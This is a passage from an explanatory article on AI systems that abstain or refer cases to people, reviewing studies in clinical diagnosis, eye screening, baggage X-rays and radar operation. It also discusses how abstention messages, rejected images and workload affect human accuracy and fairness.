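| | No AI | Mostly wrong predictions shown | Same predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment: accuracy | 62% | 50%* | 55% |
| Treatment: false negatives | 31% | 41%* | 42%* |
| Treatment: false positives | 40% | 55%* | 41% |
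| Diagnosis: accuracy | 63% | 53%* | 62% |
| Diagnosis: false negatives | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Diagnosis: false positives | 28% | 44%* | 21% |

Wrong predictions lowered treatment accuracy by 12 percentage points, from 62 to 50 percent, because of automation bias. Withholding them raised accuracy to 55 percent. Jabbour and colleagues compared each AI condition only with the baseline, so they did not test whether this 5-point improvement was significant. The remaining 7-point gap from the baseline was not significant. In the reliability formula, the fallback accuracy h was 0.55 on these decisions and the unaided accuracy u_r was 0.62. The best estimate is that abstention made people somewhat worse at the withheld decisions, but the data are also consistent with no effect.

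The false negatives are more worrying. Since the model was wrong on nearly all of these predictions, it had usually given low scores to patients who had the condition. Withholding those misleading scores led to about as many missed treatments (42 percent) as showing them (41 percent). Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreating respiratory failure may do more harm than overtreating it.

The evidence for undertreatment is one result, significant at the 5 percent level, on an outcome that was not the study's main one. Jabbour and colleagues had registered diagnostic accuracy as the main outcome before collecting data, but they put treatment first in the paper because treatment is what affects patients. Withholding the predictions restored diagnostic accuracy almost completely, and the rise in false negatives from 39 to 46 percent was not significant. The effects on diagnosis and treatment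 were in the same direction, though.

The arrangement still seems to have helped overall. On the 107 predictions that were mostly right, treatment accuracy rose from 76 percent without AI to 81 percent in the group that saw all predictions and 83 percent in the group with abstentions. Weighting the two sets of predictions by size gives an overall accuracy of about 73 percent without AI, 75 percent with all predictions shown and 77 percent with some withheld. These figures are rough, and the last depends on a selector that already had access to the diagnoses.

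### Reading silence as "no disease"

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the model's abstention as a sign that the disease was absent. If so, they should have said "yes" less often whether or not the patient had the condition, which would raise false negatives and lower false positives. The diagnoses fit this well, with false negatives up 7 points and false positives down 7. The treatments fit less well, because false negatives rose by 11 points while false positives hardly changed. The confidence intervals are too wide for either pattern to be decisive.

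All of these clinicians had passed the comprehension check. But the check offered only three options, and they could not continue until they chose the correct one, so passing it is weak evidence that a clinician will remember the point when looking at a patient.

Jabbour and colleagues also suggest availability bias as an explanation. People judge things to be more likely when they come to mind easily, and the causes with visible scores would come to mind more easily than the one without. A clinician may also stop looking for heart failure because a high score for pneumonia seems to explain the patient's breathlessness. That would often be a mistake in these patients, since the causes can occur together.

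Experience with decision support tools may protect against the effect. Abstention raised false negatives by 13 points over the baseline among the 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool in their practice, compared with 2 points among the 78 who had. Accuracy returned fully to the baseline among clinicians with experience, but recovered only 3 of 12 lost points among those without. The study was too small to test these differences formally, and the experienced clinicians were also older, more often male and more often physicians. Length of training did not show the same pattern, as false negatives rose by 11 points among physicians and by 10 among physician assistants and nurse practitioners.

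Because the cases without AI always came first, tiredness could have caused some of the extra false negatives. But a general decline in performance is unlikely, because false negatives did not rise on the 107 predictions that the model mostly got right.

When a disease was rare in a model's training data, the model's abstention should raise a doctor's suspicion rather than reassure. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, applied three learning-to-defer methods to chest X-rays. Only 3.2 percent of the training images showed a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). When the methods referred about 10 percent of all images, they referred between 38 and 48 percent of those with a pneumothorax. If the condition was as common in the test images as in training, it was present in roughly 12 to 16 percent of the referred images. A model trained on few examples of a disease is seldom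 confident that the disease is present, so it abstains on a disproportionate share of the sick patients.

The experiment's setting limits how well its numbers apply to a hospital. The survey took about 20 minutes, nobody's treatment depended on the answers, and the clinicians had only brief instructions on the tool. Under real pressure, they might look more carefully at a condition without a score, and with months of use they might learn what an abstention means. But the selector was better than any real one could be. A working system has to rely on its own estimates of uncertainty, so it would show some confident errors and withhold more correct predictions. Both would reduce the benefit of abstaining, and clinicians would still misread the message.

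### One question instead of three

An earlier experiment, reported in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021), found that people did better when they knew about the referral. It used photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. Wind and heat often trigger these cameras, so a model first filters out the empty pictures. The model referred about 1 percent of the photographs to people because their scores fell in a range where it was less reliable than a person.

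The 198 participants, recruited online, each judged 80 referred photographs and decided whether an animal was present. Each participant saw 20 photographs with each of four kinds of message:

| | Model's guess hidden | Model's guess shown |
|---|---|---|
| Referral not mentioned | 58.4% correct | about 56% correct |
| Referral mentioned | 61.9% correct | about 59% correct |

The figures in the right-hand column follow from the averages that Bondi and colleagues report. Mentioning the referral raised accuracy by 3 points on average, and showing the guess lowered it by 2.4 points. Both differences were significant. By design, the model's guess was right on exactly half the photographs, so it was useless as advice.

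The model's guesses lowered accuracy, rather than the good and bad advice cancelling out, because the participants and the model tended to fail on the same photographs. When the model was right, about 70 percent of participants agreed with it without seeing its guess, so the guess could correct few people. When the model was wrong, only 45 percent agreed with it without seeing its guess, so the guess could mislead more people. Showing the guess without mentioning the referral raised accuracy by 5.1 points on photographs the model got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on those it got wrong.

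Bondi and colleagues think mentioning the referral helped because participants inferred that the picture was difficult and concentrated harder. They did not measure how long people looked, so this is a guess. The clinicians in the later study also rated cases as slightly harder when the model had abstained (1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 1.17 without AI), but they did not miss fewer diagnoses.

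The number of questions may explain the difference. When there is only one question about a photograph, an abstention removes all of the model's advice, and the participant has to look at the whole picture to answer. When there are three possible diagnoses and the model abstains on one, the clinician still has scores for the other two and may rely on those alone. The response form may matter too. A participant in the Serengeti study had to mark a point between "definitely no animal" and "definitely animal", whereas a clinician who forgot about steroids left them unselected, which the survey counted by default as a decision not to treat.

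Neither study varied the number of questions, so this explanation is untested. The studies also differed in the participants' expertise, the stakes and how cases were chosen, and Bondi and colleagues expected that their result would not hold for every dataset or level of expertise. However, *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of studies of people working with AI, reports a third experiment, *Human-AI Collaboration* by Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues, in which delegation from an AI improved people's performance whether or not they knew of it.

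An abstention can also change how people treat the model's later advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had 455 people make eight decisions about personal finance with an AI adviser. For some participants, the adviser abstained on two of the decisions, showing only "No advice available." On the last two decisions, everyone received sound advice. Among participants who rated their own financial skills highly, 38.2 percent of answers followed this advice if the adviser had always given advice, compared with 53.3 percent if it had earlier abstained. Among the others, the share was slightly lower after abstentions, falling from 73.4 to 68.1 percent, but this difference could be due to chance.

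The self-rated experts also reported less mental effort when the adviser sometimes abstained, and Wolczynski and colleagues think constant advice wears such people out. The comparison may slightly overstate the benefit of abstention, because in place of the two abstentions the other group got advice to pick one option when another was just as good, which is irritating. Wolczynski and colleagues checked whether disagreement with such advice explained the result and found no sign that it did. If the effect carries over to medicine, telling clinicians that the model has abstained affects reliability on the cases where it gives a verdict as well as on those where it abstains.

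### Showing uncertainty, and scoring it

Some systems display uncertainty as an ordinary output. *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of one that examines growths in the colon during a colonoscopy. The system labels each growth "adenoma" (a type that can turn into cancer), "non-adenoma" or "no-prediction", and the label can change from one video frame to the next. Twenty-one endoscopists from five countries diagnosed 504 growths from video clips, first without these labels and then, at least two weeks later, with them.

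The endoscopists' accuracy rose from 76.8 to 80.2 percent, and they used the AI's advice selectively. When they had disagreed with the AI, they switched to its diagnosis 28 percent of the time if they judged its confidence to be very low and 89 percent of the time if they judged it to be very high. This was sensible, because the AI was right on 67 percent of the growths in the very-low-confidence group and 91 percent of those in the very-high-confidence group. The display gave no confidence score, but the endoscopists seem to have inferred confidence from how steadily a label stayed on the screen and how often "no-prediction" appeared.

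The AI's own accuracy was either 84.9 or 72.9 percent, depending on how one scores its abstentions. On average, an endoscopist read the output as uncertain, or did not notice it, for 71 of the 504 growths. Leaving those out gives 84.9 percent, which is the accuracy on kept cases, a. Counting them as errors gives c·a, where c is the coverage:

(433/504) × 0.849 = 0.729.

When an algorithm read the same output instead of a person, the two figures were 84.5 and 79.3 percent. Their ratio implies a coverage of about 94 percent, which leaves about 31 growths uncertain. The endoscopists therefore judged the device's output uncertain more than twice as often as the algorithm did.

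The choice of score affects the study's main claim, that endoscopists and AI together outperformed either alone. At 80.2 percent, the two together did better than the AI alone if its abstentions count as errors, and worse if they are left out. Neither score suits a system that refers its uncertain cases to a person for a decision. The appropriate figure is R = c·a + (1 − c)·h. With the endoscopists' reading of the output, R is 0.729 + 0.141h, which exceeds 0.802 if h is above 0.52. Without AI, the endoscopists were right on 68.5 percent of the growths they classified with low confidence. If they did as well on the 71 growths on which the AI abstained, R would be about 0.83.

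Letting the AI decide the growths it classified might have been slightly more accurate than having endoscopists weigh its advice on every growth. Nobody tested that arrangement, and the calculation counts a missed adenoma as no worse than a false alarm. A report on an abstaining system should give at least the coverage and the accuracy on the cases it classifies, since a reader can work out the other scores from those two.

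Reverberi and colleagues did not compare the display with one that always gave a verdict, so their results do not show that the uncertain state itself helped. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, did compare two alarm formats, in a simulated subway baggage check. One alarm had two messages, "Danger" and "Safe". The other added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less confident judgements. Students viewed 100 X-ray images with each alarm, and 30 percent of the images contained a forbidden item such as a knife. Separate groups worked with systems that were right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time.

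Zhou measured performance by d′, which is 0 for guessing and increases as the rate of detected items rises above the rate of false alarms. With two messages, d′ rose as the system became more reliable, and people using the system did better than the system alone at every level of reliability. With four messages, d′ was highest at 80 percent reliability. At 90 percent it was 1.87, below the 2.56 that the system would have reached alone.

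Zhou concludes that graded messages suit less reliable systems and that two messages suit reliable ones. The detection results support only the second conclusion, because the formats differed significantly only at 90 percent reliability. The case for graded messages at 70 percent rests on interviews and on ratings of trust, which did not differ significantly. Zhou argues that graded messages did poorly at 90 percent because fine distinctions lose their value when the system is nearly always right. But the distinction was still useful at that level, and the students failed to use it. By the experiment's settings, about 2 in 9 bags marked "Possible safe" contained a forbidden item, compared with 1 in 57 marked "Safe".

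With six students in each group, chance may have played a large part. However, people using a good alarm often do worse than the alarm would alone. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) reports an experiment in which 80 students relied too little on an alarm that was better than they were. Telling them after each decision whether they had been right reduced the problem. Such feedback is hard to give in medicine, where the right answer may take months to emerge.

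All four of Zhou's messages lean towards one answer, even "Possible safe", so none of them is an abstention. A doctor who sees "uncertain" isn't pointed towards either answer, but may still lean towards one.

### What the message should say

"No diagnosis found" is a poor phrase for an abstention because it can mean either that the software found no disease or that it could not decide. An experiment on mammograms suggests that the first reading is dangerous. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, had students without medical training search 300 images for 30 cancers, using software that failed to flag 10 of the cancers. In one version, the software showed "Cancer Present" on suspicious images and nothing on the rest. In another, it also marked the rest "Cancer Absent". Students were more likely to miss unflagged cancers, relative to flagged ones, when every image carried a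 message.

The wording had less consistent effects. When "Cancer Likely" replaced "Cancer Present" and the other images stayed blank, the students missed more of the flagged cancers than of the unflagged ones, a result that Patterson and Kunar could not explain. In all versions, a blank screen or a negative message meant that the software had found nothing. The experiment therefore tests how people respond to negative verdicts, and applying it to abstentions is an inference. It implies that if software leaves negative cases blank, it needs to mark abstentions visibly.

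A better message for one of the respiratory patients might read: "Heart failure: no verdict. The X-ray and the blood tests point in different directions. Heart failure has not been ruled out. Of 100 earlier patients without a verdict, 30 had it. Please record yes or no." The numbers are invented, and no study has tested the message as a whole. The evidence for its parts varies:

- **Saying that there is no verdict.** Bondi and colleagues tested a notice of this kind, and it helped lay people with a single question. Jabbour and colleagues tested one on clinicians with three questions, and missed treatments rose above the baseline. The notice alone is therefore not enough.
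- **Saying that the disease is still possible.** This is an inference. The clinicians read something similar once, before their first AI case, and a reminder beside each abstention might work better.
- **Giving the reason.** This is also an inference. The reason would tell a doctor whether to repeat the X-ray or order a different test. *Learning from AVA* (2026) describes how people reacted to a research assistant that gives a brief reason when evidence is insufficient and directs them elsewhere. Some welcomed this, while others saw it as a limitation of the system.
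- **Saying how often the disease was present in earlier abstentions.** Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling people that referred cases may be an uneven mix, but did not test it. In their experiment, 226 people classified galaxies as smooth or not. They got 72 percent of the smooth ones right when these made up half of the images, but only 62 percent when they made up nine tenths, possibly because long runs of the same answer made people doubt themselves. A stated rate could correct such expectations. It could also lead doctors to flag weaker signs, as the Stockholm radiologists did when half of their images showed cancer.
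- **Asking for a yes or no on each disease.** This is an inference from the respiratory study, where missed diagnoses, which required a number for every cause, rose less than missed treatments, which required only leaving a box empty.

The abstention message leaves out the model's tentative answer. Bondi and colleagues directly tested the effect of leaving it out, but the guess in their study was right only half of the time. The endoscopists benefited from seeing a diagnosis along with signs of how reliable it was. A hospital should therefore measure how often the model's best guess is right on abstained cases before showing it to clinicians, since the model's overall accuracy will be higher.

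## Eye screening in Thailand: images that cannot be graded

A patient whose photograph is too blurred to read needs another photograph or a different examination, and a clearer message does little to help. In the Thai clinics where Google tried out an eye-screening system, having a different examination meant travelling on another day.

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that high blood sugar does to the blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye. It can lead to blindness, and treatment works best before the patient notices symptoms, so health services regularly photograph diabetic patients' retinas. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020).

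### Eleven clinics

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. Before the system arrived, a nurse photographed the retina, looked at the picture and sent it to an eye doctor, who usually worked elsewhere. Most nurses felt able to tell whether there was disease but not how severe it was. Nurses emailed normal-looking pictures in batches covering several weeks and typically had the results one to two weeks later. Some sent suspicious pictures by instant message and usually heard back within days.

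Google's system was supposed to return a result in less than ten minutes. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and designed it to reject any image below a certain quality, because a blur or a dark area might hide signs of disease. But the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images.

Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or could not easily take time off work. The nurses were frustrated, especially when they could see no disease in a rejected image and thought the trip unnecessary. Some spent time retaking or editing images to get them accepted. Slow internet connections added to the delays. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two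 hours.

A strict quality requirement makes the system more accurate on the images it grades. If a dark corner hides a bleeding vessel, the system may report a healthy eye, and rejecting the image prevents that error. But rejections burden the patient and the nurse, and the accuracy figure does not include that burden. *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Raumviboonsuk et al., 2018) reported Google's earlier validation in Thailand. It analysed 25,326 gradable images, so it could not have measured this burden. In Chow's rule, the patient's journey belongs in d, the cost of a referral, but a threshold chosen in a laboratory will probably leave it out.

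In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), Beede explains that during the study the researchers stopped automatically referring patients whose images were ungradable and had eye specialists review the images alongside the patients' medical records. Beede writes that this reduced unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety, but gives no figures.

A specialist can sometimes read an image that software has rejected, because standards for what is gradable differ. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a review of deployments, cites one in which the software rejected 36 percent of images and the ophthalmologist 16 percent. Human graders also disagree with each other. In a Kenyan study, *The diagnostic accuracy of diabetes retinopathy screening*, one grader found 105 images ungradable, but two others both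 considered 30 of them gradable. The more lenient graders were not necessarily right. One of them judged 46 of the 105 images gradable and saw no retinopathy in 34 of those, but either the eyes were healthy or the poor images hid the disease.

### The prospective study

Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, tested the system on 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The system gave results immediately, and regional retina specialists also read every image as a safety measure. A separate panel of specialists provided the correct answers. For sight-threatening disease, sensitivity was 91.4 percent for the system and 84.8 percent for the regional specialists. Specificity was about 95 percent for both.

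In total, 31.5 percent of patients were referred because of ungradable images, retinopathy, swelling at the centre of the retina or poor eyesight. This figure does not show how many people had to travel because of a bad photograph. The study also left out anyone for whom staff could not photograph either eye, and a camera-based system can do least for these patients.

In their 2022 commentary *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, Yuan and Lee describe several supposed advantages of the system as "implied but unproven". These include the claims that patients who get a result on the spot are more likely to go to the specialist, and that software judges more objectively than hurried staff which images are ungradable. They add that a referral may not help the patient if the local health system has no specialist care.

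### What other systems do with an unreadable image

IDx-DR, which the US Food and Drug Administration authorised in 2018, was the first system allowed to make this diagnosis without a doctor reading the images. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes how it handles poor photographs. The software checks quality within seconds, while the patient is still at the camera, so the operator can retake any photographs that are not good enough. If three attempts fail, the software recommends drops to dilate the pupils. About 65 percent of participants needed only one set of photographs, and 24 percent needed the drops. The software returned "insufficient image quality" for 33 of 852 participants (4 percent). Expert photographers with better equipment obtained readable images of all 33.

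A newer American system, AEYE-DS, needs one photograph of each eye. The operator has three attempts, then gives dilating drops and has three more. If those also fail, the system returns no result. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for the manufacturer, report in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* that it could grade more than 99 percent of participants in each of three trials. They object that IDx-DR depends too often on dilation, which they say only eye-care professionals can perform.

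British programmes have a person look at the image before anyone examines the patient. The UK National Screening Committee's *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026), an external review, describes how software in Scotland reads images first and passes those that are ungradable or show disease to a human grader. A proposal for England would do much the same, but would also send graders a random 10 percent of the images the software had cleared. If human graders in England cannot read an image either, the patient has an examination with a slit lamp, a microscope for looking into the eye directly. The review found enough evidence to try the English proposal in practice, but no study that had tested the whole arrangement.

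Retaking a photograph takes a minute, while dilating the pupils takes longer and blurs the patient's vision for a few hours. If a specialist reads the picture remotely, the patient only has to wait. A trip to a hospital is the greatest burden on the patient, so it makes sense to try the other options first. The original Thai procedure was to send patients to a hospital as soon as the software rejected the image.

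### Counting the ungradable patients

A system's reported sensitivity depends on how researchers handle patients it could not grade. They can exclude these patients, as *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy* did in Spain, where this was harmless because only 4 of 1,996 images were ungradable. They can also count them as positive, on the grounds that someone will examine them. Neither method accounts for patients who never reach the specialist.

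The middle column of the table uses results from the IDx-DR trial, in which the system detected 173 of the 198 gradable patients with disease. Another 10 patients with disease were ungradable. The attendance figures are hypothetical. The last column describes an invented clinic with 100 diseased patients. The software rejects a fifth of them, as it did with images in Thailand, and detects 90 percent of the rest.

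| Ungradable patients with disease | IDx-DR trial | Invented clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 173/198 = 87.4% | 72/80 = 90% |
| Referred, and all attend | 183/208 = 88.0% | 92/100 = 92% |
| Referred, and half attend | 178/208 = 85.6% | 82/100 = 82% |
| Referred, and none attend | 173/208 = 83.2% | 72/100 = 72% |

When few images are rejected, the choice of method makes little difference. But in the invented clinic, the same software and photographs give figures from 72 to 92 percent, depending on whether people make the journey. The table assumes that the specialist recognises the disease in everyone who comes and that all patients with a positive result attend. If some of these patients also stay away, every figure falls.

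In the reliability formula, a referred patient who never arrives counts as a case without a correct decision. The fallback accuracy h therefore cannot exceed the attendance rate among referred patients, however good the specialist is.

Healthy patients do most of the travelling. If the invented clinic also screens 900 people without disease, and the software rejects the photographs of a fifth of them too, the clinic sends 180 healthy people to a specialist because the software could not grade their photographs. If the software has a specificity of 95 percent on the other 720, the clinic sends another 36 because of false alarms.

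### Who gets rejected most often

Cataracts, which cloud the lens of the eye, and small pupils spoil photographs of the retina, and both become more common with age. The review of deployments found that between 3 and 24 percent of images were ungradable, and six of its studies mentioned cataracts or similar clouding as a cause.

Researchers in the IDx-DR trial could not fully analyse data from 73 participants. Of these, 48 percent had a clouded lens or one that graders could not assess, compared with 10 percent of the other participants. The 73 were also more often 65 or older (48 against 31 percent) and more often Black (47 against 28 percent). Abràmoff and colleagues report a significant difference only for the lens, but a simple comparison of the proportions puts each of the other two differences at about three standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance. The software did not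 cause all 73 exclusions, since 40 of these people lacked a complete reference grading.

Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025), in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, ran eight commercial systems on images from about 200,000 screening visits in north-east London. They counted an unreadable image as a positive result because it would go to a human grader. Among patients without disease that needed referral, all eight systems flagged those aged 75 and over more often than those aged 45 to 59. One flagged 56 percent of the older group and 33 percent of the younger. The rates did not vary consistently by ethnicity, with White patients flagged most often by four systems and Black patients by the other four. Because the rates combine unreadable images, false alarms and mild disease, they show which groups would be sent to human graders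 more often, but not exactly why.

The patients whose images are most often ungradable vary with the disease and the type of image. *Retinograd-AI* assessed a different kind of retinal image in people with inherited eye diseases. It accepted 39 percent of images from children under 15 as gradable, compared with about 80 percent from patients over 50.

Abstaining more often on one group might seem to protect it, since people then decide its difficult cases. But *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that abstention can widen the gap in accuracy on the kept cases, even as average accuracy improves. An invented example shows how this can happen:

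| | Patients | Errors if the machine decides all | Patients referred | Errors among them | Accuracy before | Accuracy on kept cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 900 | 45 | 90 | 36 | 95% | 98.9% |
| Minority | 100 | 30 | 20 | 4 | 70% | 67.5% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 75 | 110 | 40 | 92.5% | 96.1% |

For the majority group, the machine has low confidence when it is wrong, so referral removes most of its errors. For the minority group, it is often confidently wrong, and most of the cases it refers are ones it would have got right. It refers minority cases twice as often, yet it is still less accurate on the minority cases it keeps. The arrangement looks successful if you read only the bottom row. According to the same paper, abstention can work well if the model is equally accurate for all groups before abstaining, but such models are hard to train.

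### Two tracks, or a verdict for everyone

Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, argue that abstention gives some people a decision made with the machine's help and others an unaided human decision, which may be slower and less consistent. If the machine is uncertain about some groups more often, their members will get unaided decisions more often. Under Britain's Equality Act, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that abstention would always pass this test, because less restrictive alternatives exist. They prefer to show the uncertain prediction with a yellow warning flag, although they say it is unclear whether this leads to better decisions.

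Their two cases are consumer credit and the risk of reoffending. The worry about unequal treatment also applies to eye screening, where age, a protected characteristic under the Act, affects how often a photograph cannot be graded. The preference for a flagged prediction applies less well. A loan officer can't predict whether an applicant will repay any better than the model can, but a specialist with a slit lamp can see a retina that the camera missed. For a patient who gets that examination, the second track may be the better one. The disadvantage is that patients have to travel for the examination and might not get there.

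Giving everyone a verdict would put all patients through the same process, but it could harm the same people more. In the London study, the system MONA detected 76.2 percent of the disease needing referral in patients aged 75 and over. When Rudnicka and colleagues added patients whose images human graders had found ungradable, and who also needed follow-up, the share that MONA flagged fell to 59.1 percent. Because this figure averages both groups, MONA must have flagged fewer than 59.1 percent of the ungradable patients. It classified more than 40 percent of them as having no disease, using images that trained people could not read.

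Like MONA, the software tested in an Indian study, *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, graded images that people would reject. Human graders found 50 eyes ungradable, 21 of them with cataracts, and the software rejected only 4 of the 50.

Whether a forced verdict finds more disease than a referral depends on how many patients go to the specialist. Suppose that, when forced to give a verdict, the machine would flag a share f of the diseased patients with poor photographs, and a share w of those flagged would go. If the machine instead referred all the diseased patients with poor photographs, a share v of them would go. The forced verdict finds more disease only if f × w is greater than v. If f is one half, patients told "you may have an eye disease" would have to be more than twice as likely to go as patients told "we could not read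 your photograph". That is possible where the hospital is far away, but patients the machine wrongly clears go home believing they are healthy, and may not have another photograph for a year or more.

A programme can measure v by following up the patients it refers. *Barriers and Determinants of Referral Adherence in AI-Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* describes a pilot in northern India that did this. The pilot advised patients with ungradable images, like those with disease, to visit the district hospital. It telephoned them a month later to ask whether they had gone and what the doctors had found.

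## Radar operators: choosing which cases to refer when people have limited time

A radar operator has to classify an approaching aircraft before it arrives, whereas a hospital can offer later appointments when referrals pile up. Each extra case leaves the operator less time for the others, so the fallback accuracy h depends on how many cases the machine refers. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, worked out which cases a machine should refer under these conditions and tested their answer on people.

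In this setting, a classifier examines a batch of objects on a radar screen, each hostile or harmless, and estimates the probability p that each is hostile. It decides some itself and refers the rest to an operator, who examines them without seeing the classifier's estimates and makes the final decision. The number of objects referred is the workload, w. At each workload, the operator has a hit rate, the share of hostile objects they call hostile, and a false alarm rate, the share of harmless objects they call hostile. As the workload grows, the hit rate falls and the false alarm rate rises.

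### The referral index

In Kaza and colleagues' illustration, the penalty is 8 for a false alarm, 12 for a missed hostile object, 0.5 for each referral and zero for a correct verdict. If the machine classifies an object itself, it chooses the verdict with the lower expected penalty, which is 8(1 − p) for "hostile" and 12p for "harmless", where p is the probability that the object is hostile. At p = 0.3 these are 5.6 and 3.6, so the machine calls the object harmless.

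If the machine refers the object, the expected cost is

0.5 + 8(1 − p) × (false alarm rate) + 12p × (1 − hit rate).

An object's referral index is the machine's expected cost minus the operator's expected cost at workload w, which is the reduction in expected cost from referring that object. The table uses the costs above and invented operator rates of 95 percent hits and 5 percent false alarms under a light workload, and 75 percent hits and 25 percent false alarms under a heavy one.

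| Probability of hostile | Machine's cost | Operator's cost, light load | Index, light load | Operator's cost, heavy load | Index, heavy load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.91 | −0.31 | 2.55 | −1.95 |
| 0.30 | 3.60 | 0.96 | 2.64 | 2.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.40 | 4.80 | 0.98 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 1.90 |
| 0.80 | 1.60 | 1.06 | 0.54 | 3.30 | −1.70 |

An object with a probability of 0.05 has a negative index even under the light load, because the operator's occasional false alarms outweigh the machine's rare errors on such objects. With these rates, the index is positive for probabilities between about 0.08 and 0.87 under the light load, but only between about 0.23 and 0.61 when the operator is busy. Chow's rule would use the same range in both situations because it assigns every referral the same cost.

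### How many cases to refer

A positive index isn't enough to justify a referral, because each new case also makes the operator less accurate on the others. Kaza and colleagues' algorithm therefore starts by fixing a workload w, calculating every object's index at that workload and selecting the w objects with the highest values. This choice is the best for that w, because the cost of the whole batch equals the cost if the machine decided everything, minus the sum of the referred objects' indices. The algorithm then repeats the calculation for every workload the operator could have and chooses the workload with the largest sum.

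Take a batch of 20 objects, six with a probability of 0.3 and fourteen with 0.05. The operator's rates are again invented.

| Objects referred | Hits / false alarms | Index of each referred object | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% / 5% | 2.64 | 7.92 |
| 4 | 90% / 10% | 2.18 | 8.72 |
| 5 | 85% / 15% | 1.72 | 8.60 |
| 6 | 75% / 25% | 0.80 | 4.80 |

The machine should refer four objects. A fifth would save 1.72 by itself, but it would lower the saving on each of the other four by 0.46, or 1.84 in total. So the machine should keep two objects that the operator would judge better than it would, even though it is no more certain about them than about the four it refers.

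An organisation can apply the method by measuring operators' hit and false alarm rates at each workload, without a theory of how operators think. But the method assumes that these rates depend only on the workload and on whether the object is hostile. This implies that a hostile object that looks ambiguous to the machine is no harder for the operator than any other hostile object. In the Dutch breast screening data, radiologists made more mistakes on the examinations the model was uncertain about. Where that happens, the index overstates the saving, most of all for the objects at the top of the ranking.

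### Two experiments with a simulated radar screen

Participants in Kaza and colleagues' experiments saw dots moving on a simulated radar display. They clicked on a dot to see its speed, altitude, origin, weapons and other details, then used a decision tree to classify it. Following the tree perfectly would give a hit rate of 87 percent and a false alarm rate of 4.6 percent. In preliminary tests, people took 9 to 15 seconds per object.

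The first experiment measured how accuracy changes with workload. The 28 participants completed 24 two-minute rounds and could rest between them. Each round had 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects, with the workloads in random order. At the end of each round, the system labelled any unclassified objects at random. Kaza and colleagues discarded the data of ten participants who had classified fewer than 55 percent of their objects. The workload presumably affected these people most, so the resulting rates describe operators who cope fairly well.

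The measured rates were within ten percentage points of those in the table, which come from a simple model. The model assumes that an operator spends 12 seconds on each object, classifies at most ten in a round by following the tree, and leaves the rest to the random labelling.

| Objects in two minutes | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or 9 | 87% | 5% |
| 12 | 81% | 12% |
| 15 | 75% | 20% |

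In the model, operators judge every object they reach equally well, and accuracy falls only because they run out of time. How much it falls depends on the default action for unfinished cases, which here was a coin toss. Kaza and colleagues chose this for convenience and note that other applications could use another default. If the five objects left over at a workload of 15 went back to a machine with an 81 percent hit rate and an 18 percent false-alarm rate, like the one in the second experiment, the overall hit and false-alarm rates would be about 85 and 9 percent. This estimate is somewhat optimistic, because a machine does worse than its average on the objects it refers, but any machine with a useful verdict should do better than a coin toss.

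The second experiment compared the referral index with a blind policy on 15 new participants, of whom 14 gave valid data. The blind policy also uses the operator's measured rates to find the best fixed workload, but picks which objects to refer at random. Each participant worked through 12 rounds under each policy, in mixed order, with batches of 30 objects. The machine classified the objects it kept with a cruder decision tree, as if it had less information than the operator. The penalties were again 8 for a false alarm and 12 for a miss, but there was no penalty for referrals.

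The blind policy referred seven objects per round. This suggests that accuracy had begun to fall well before ten objects, contrary to the simple model. Kaza and colleagues assumed that the rates changed linearly between six and nine objects. Under that assumption, seven is the best workload only if the operator's average advantage over the machine shrinks by 33 to 43 percent from six objects to nine. The index policy varied the workload from round to round but rarely referred more than nine.

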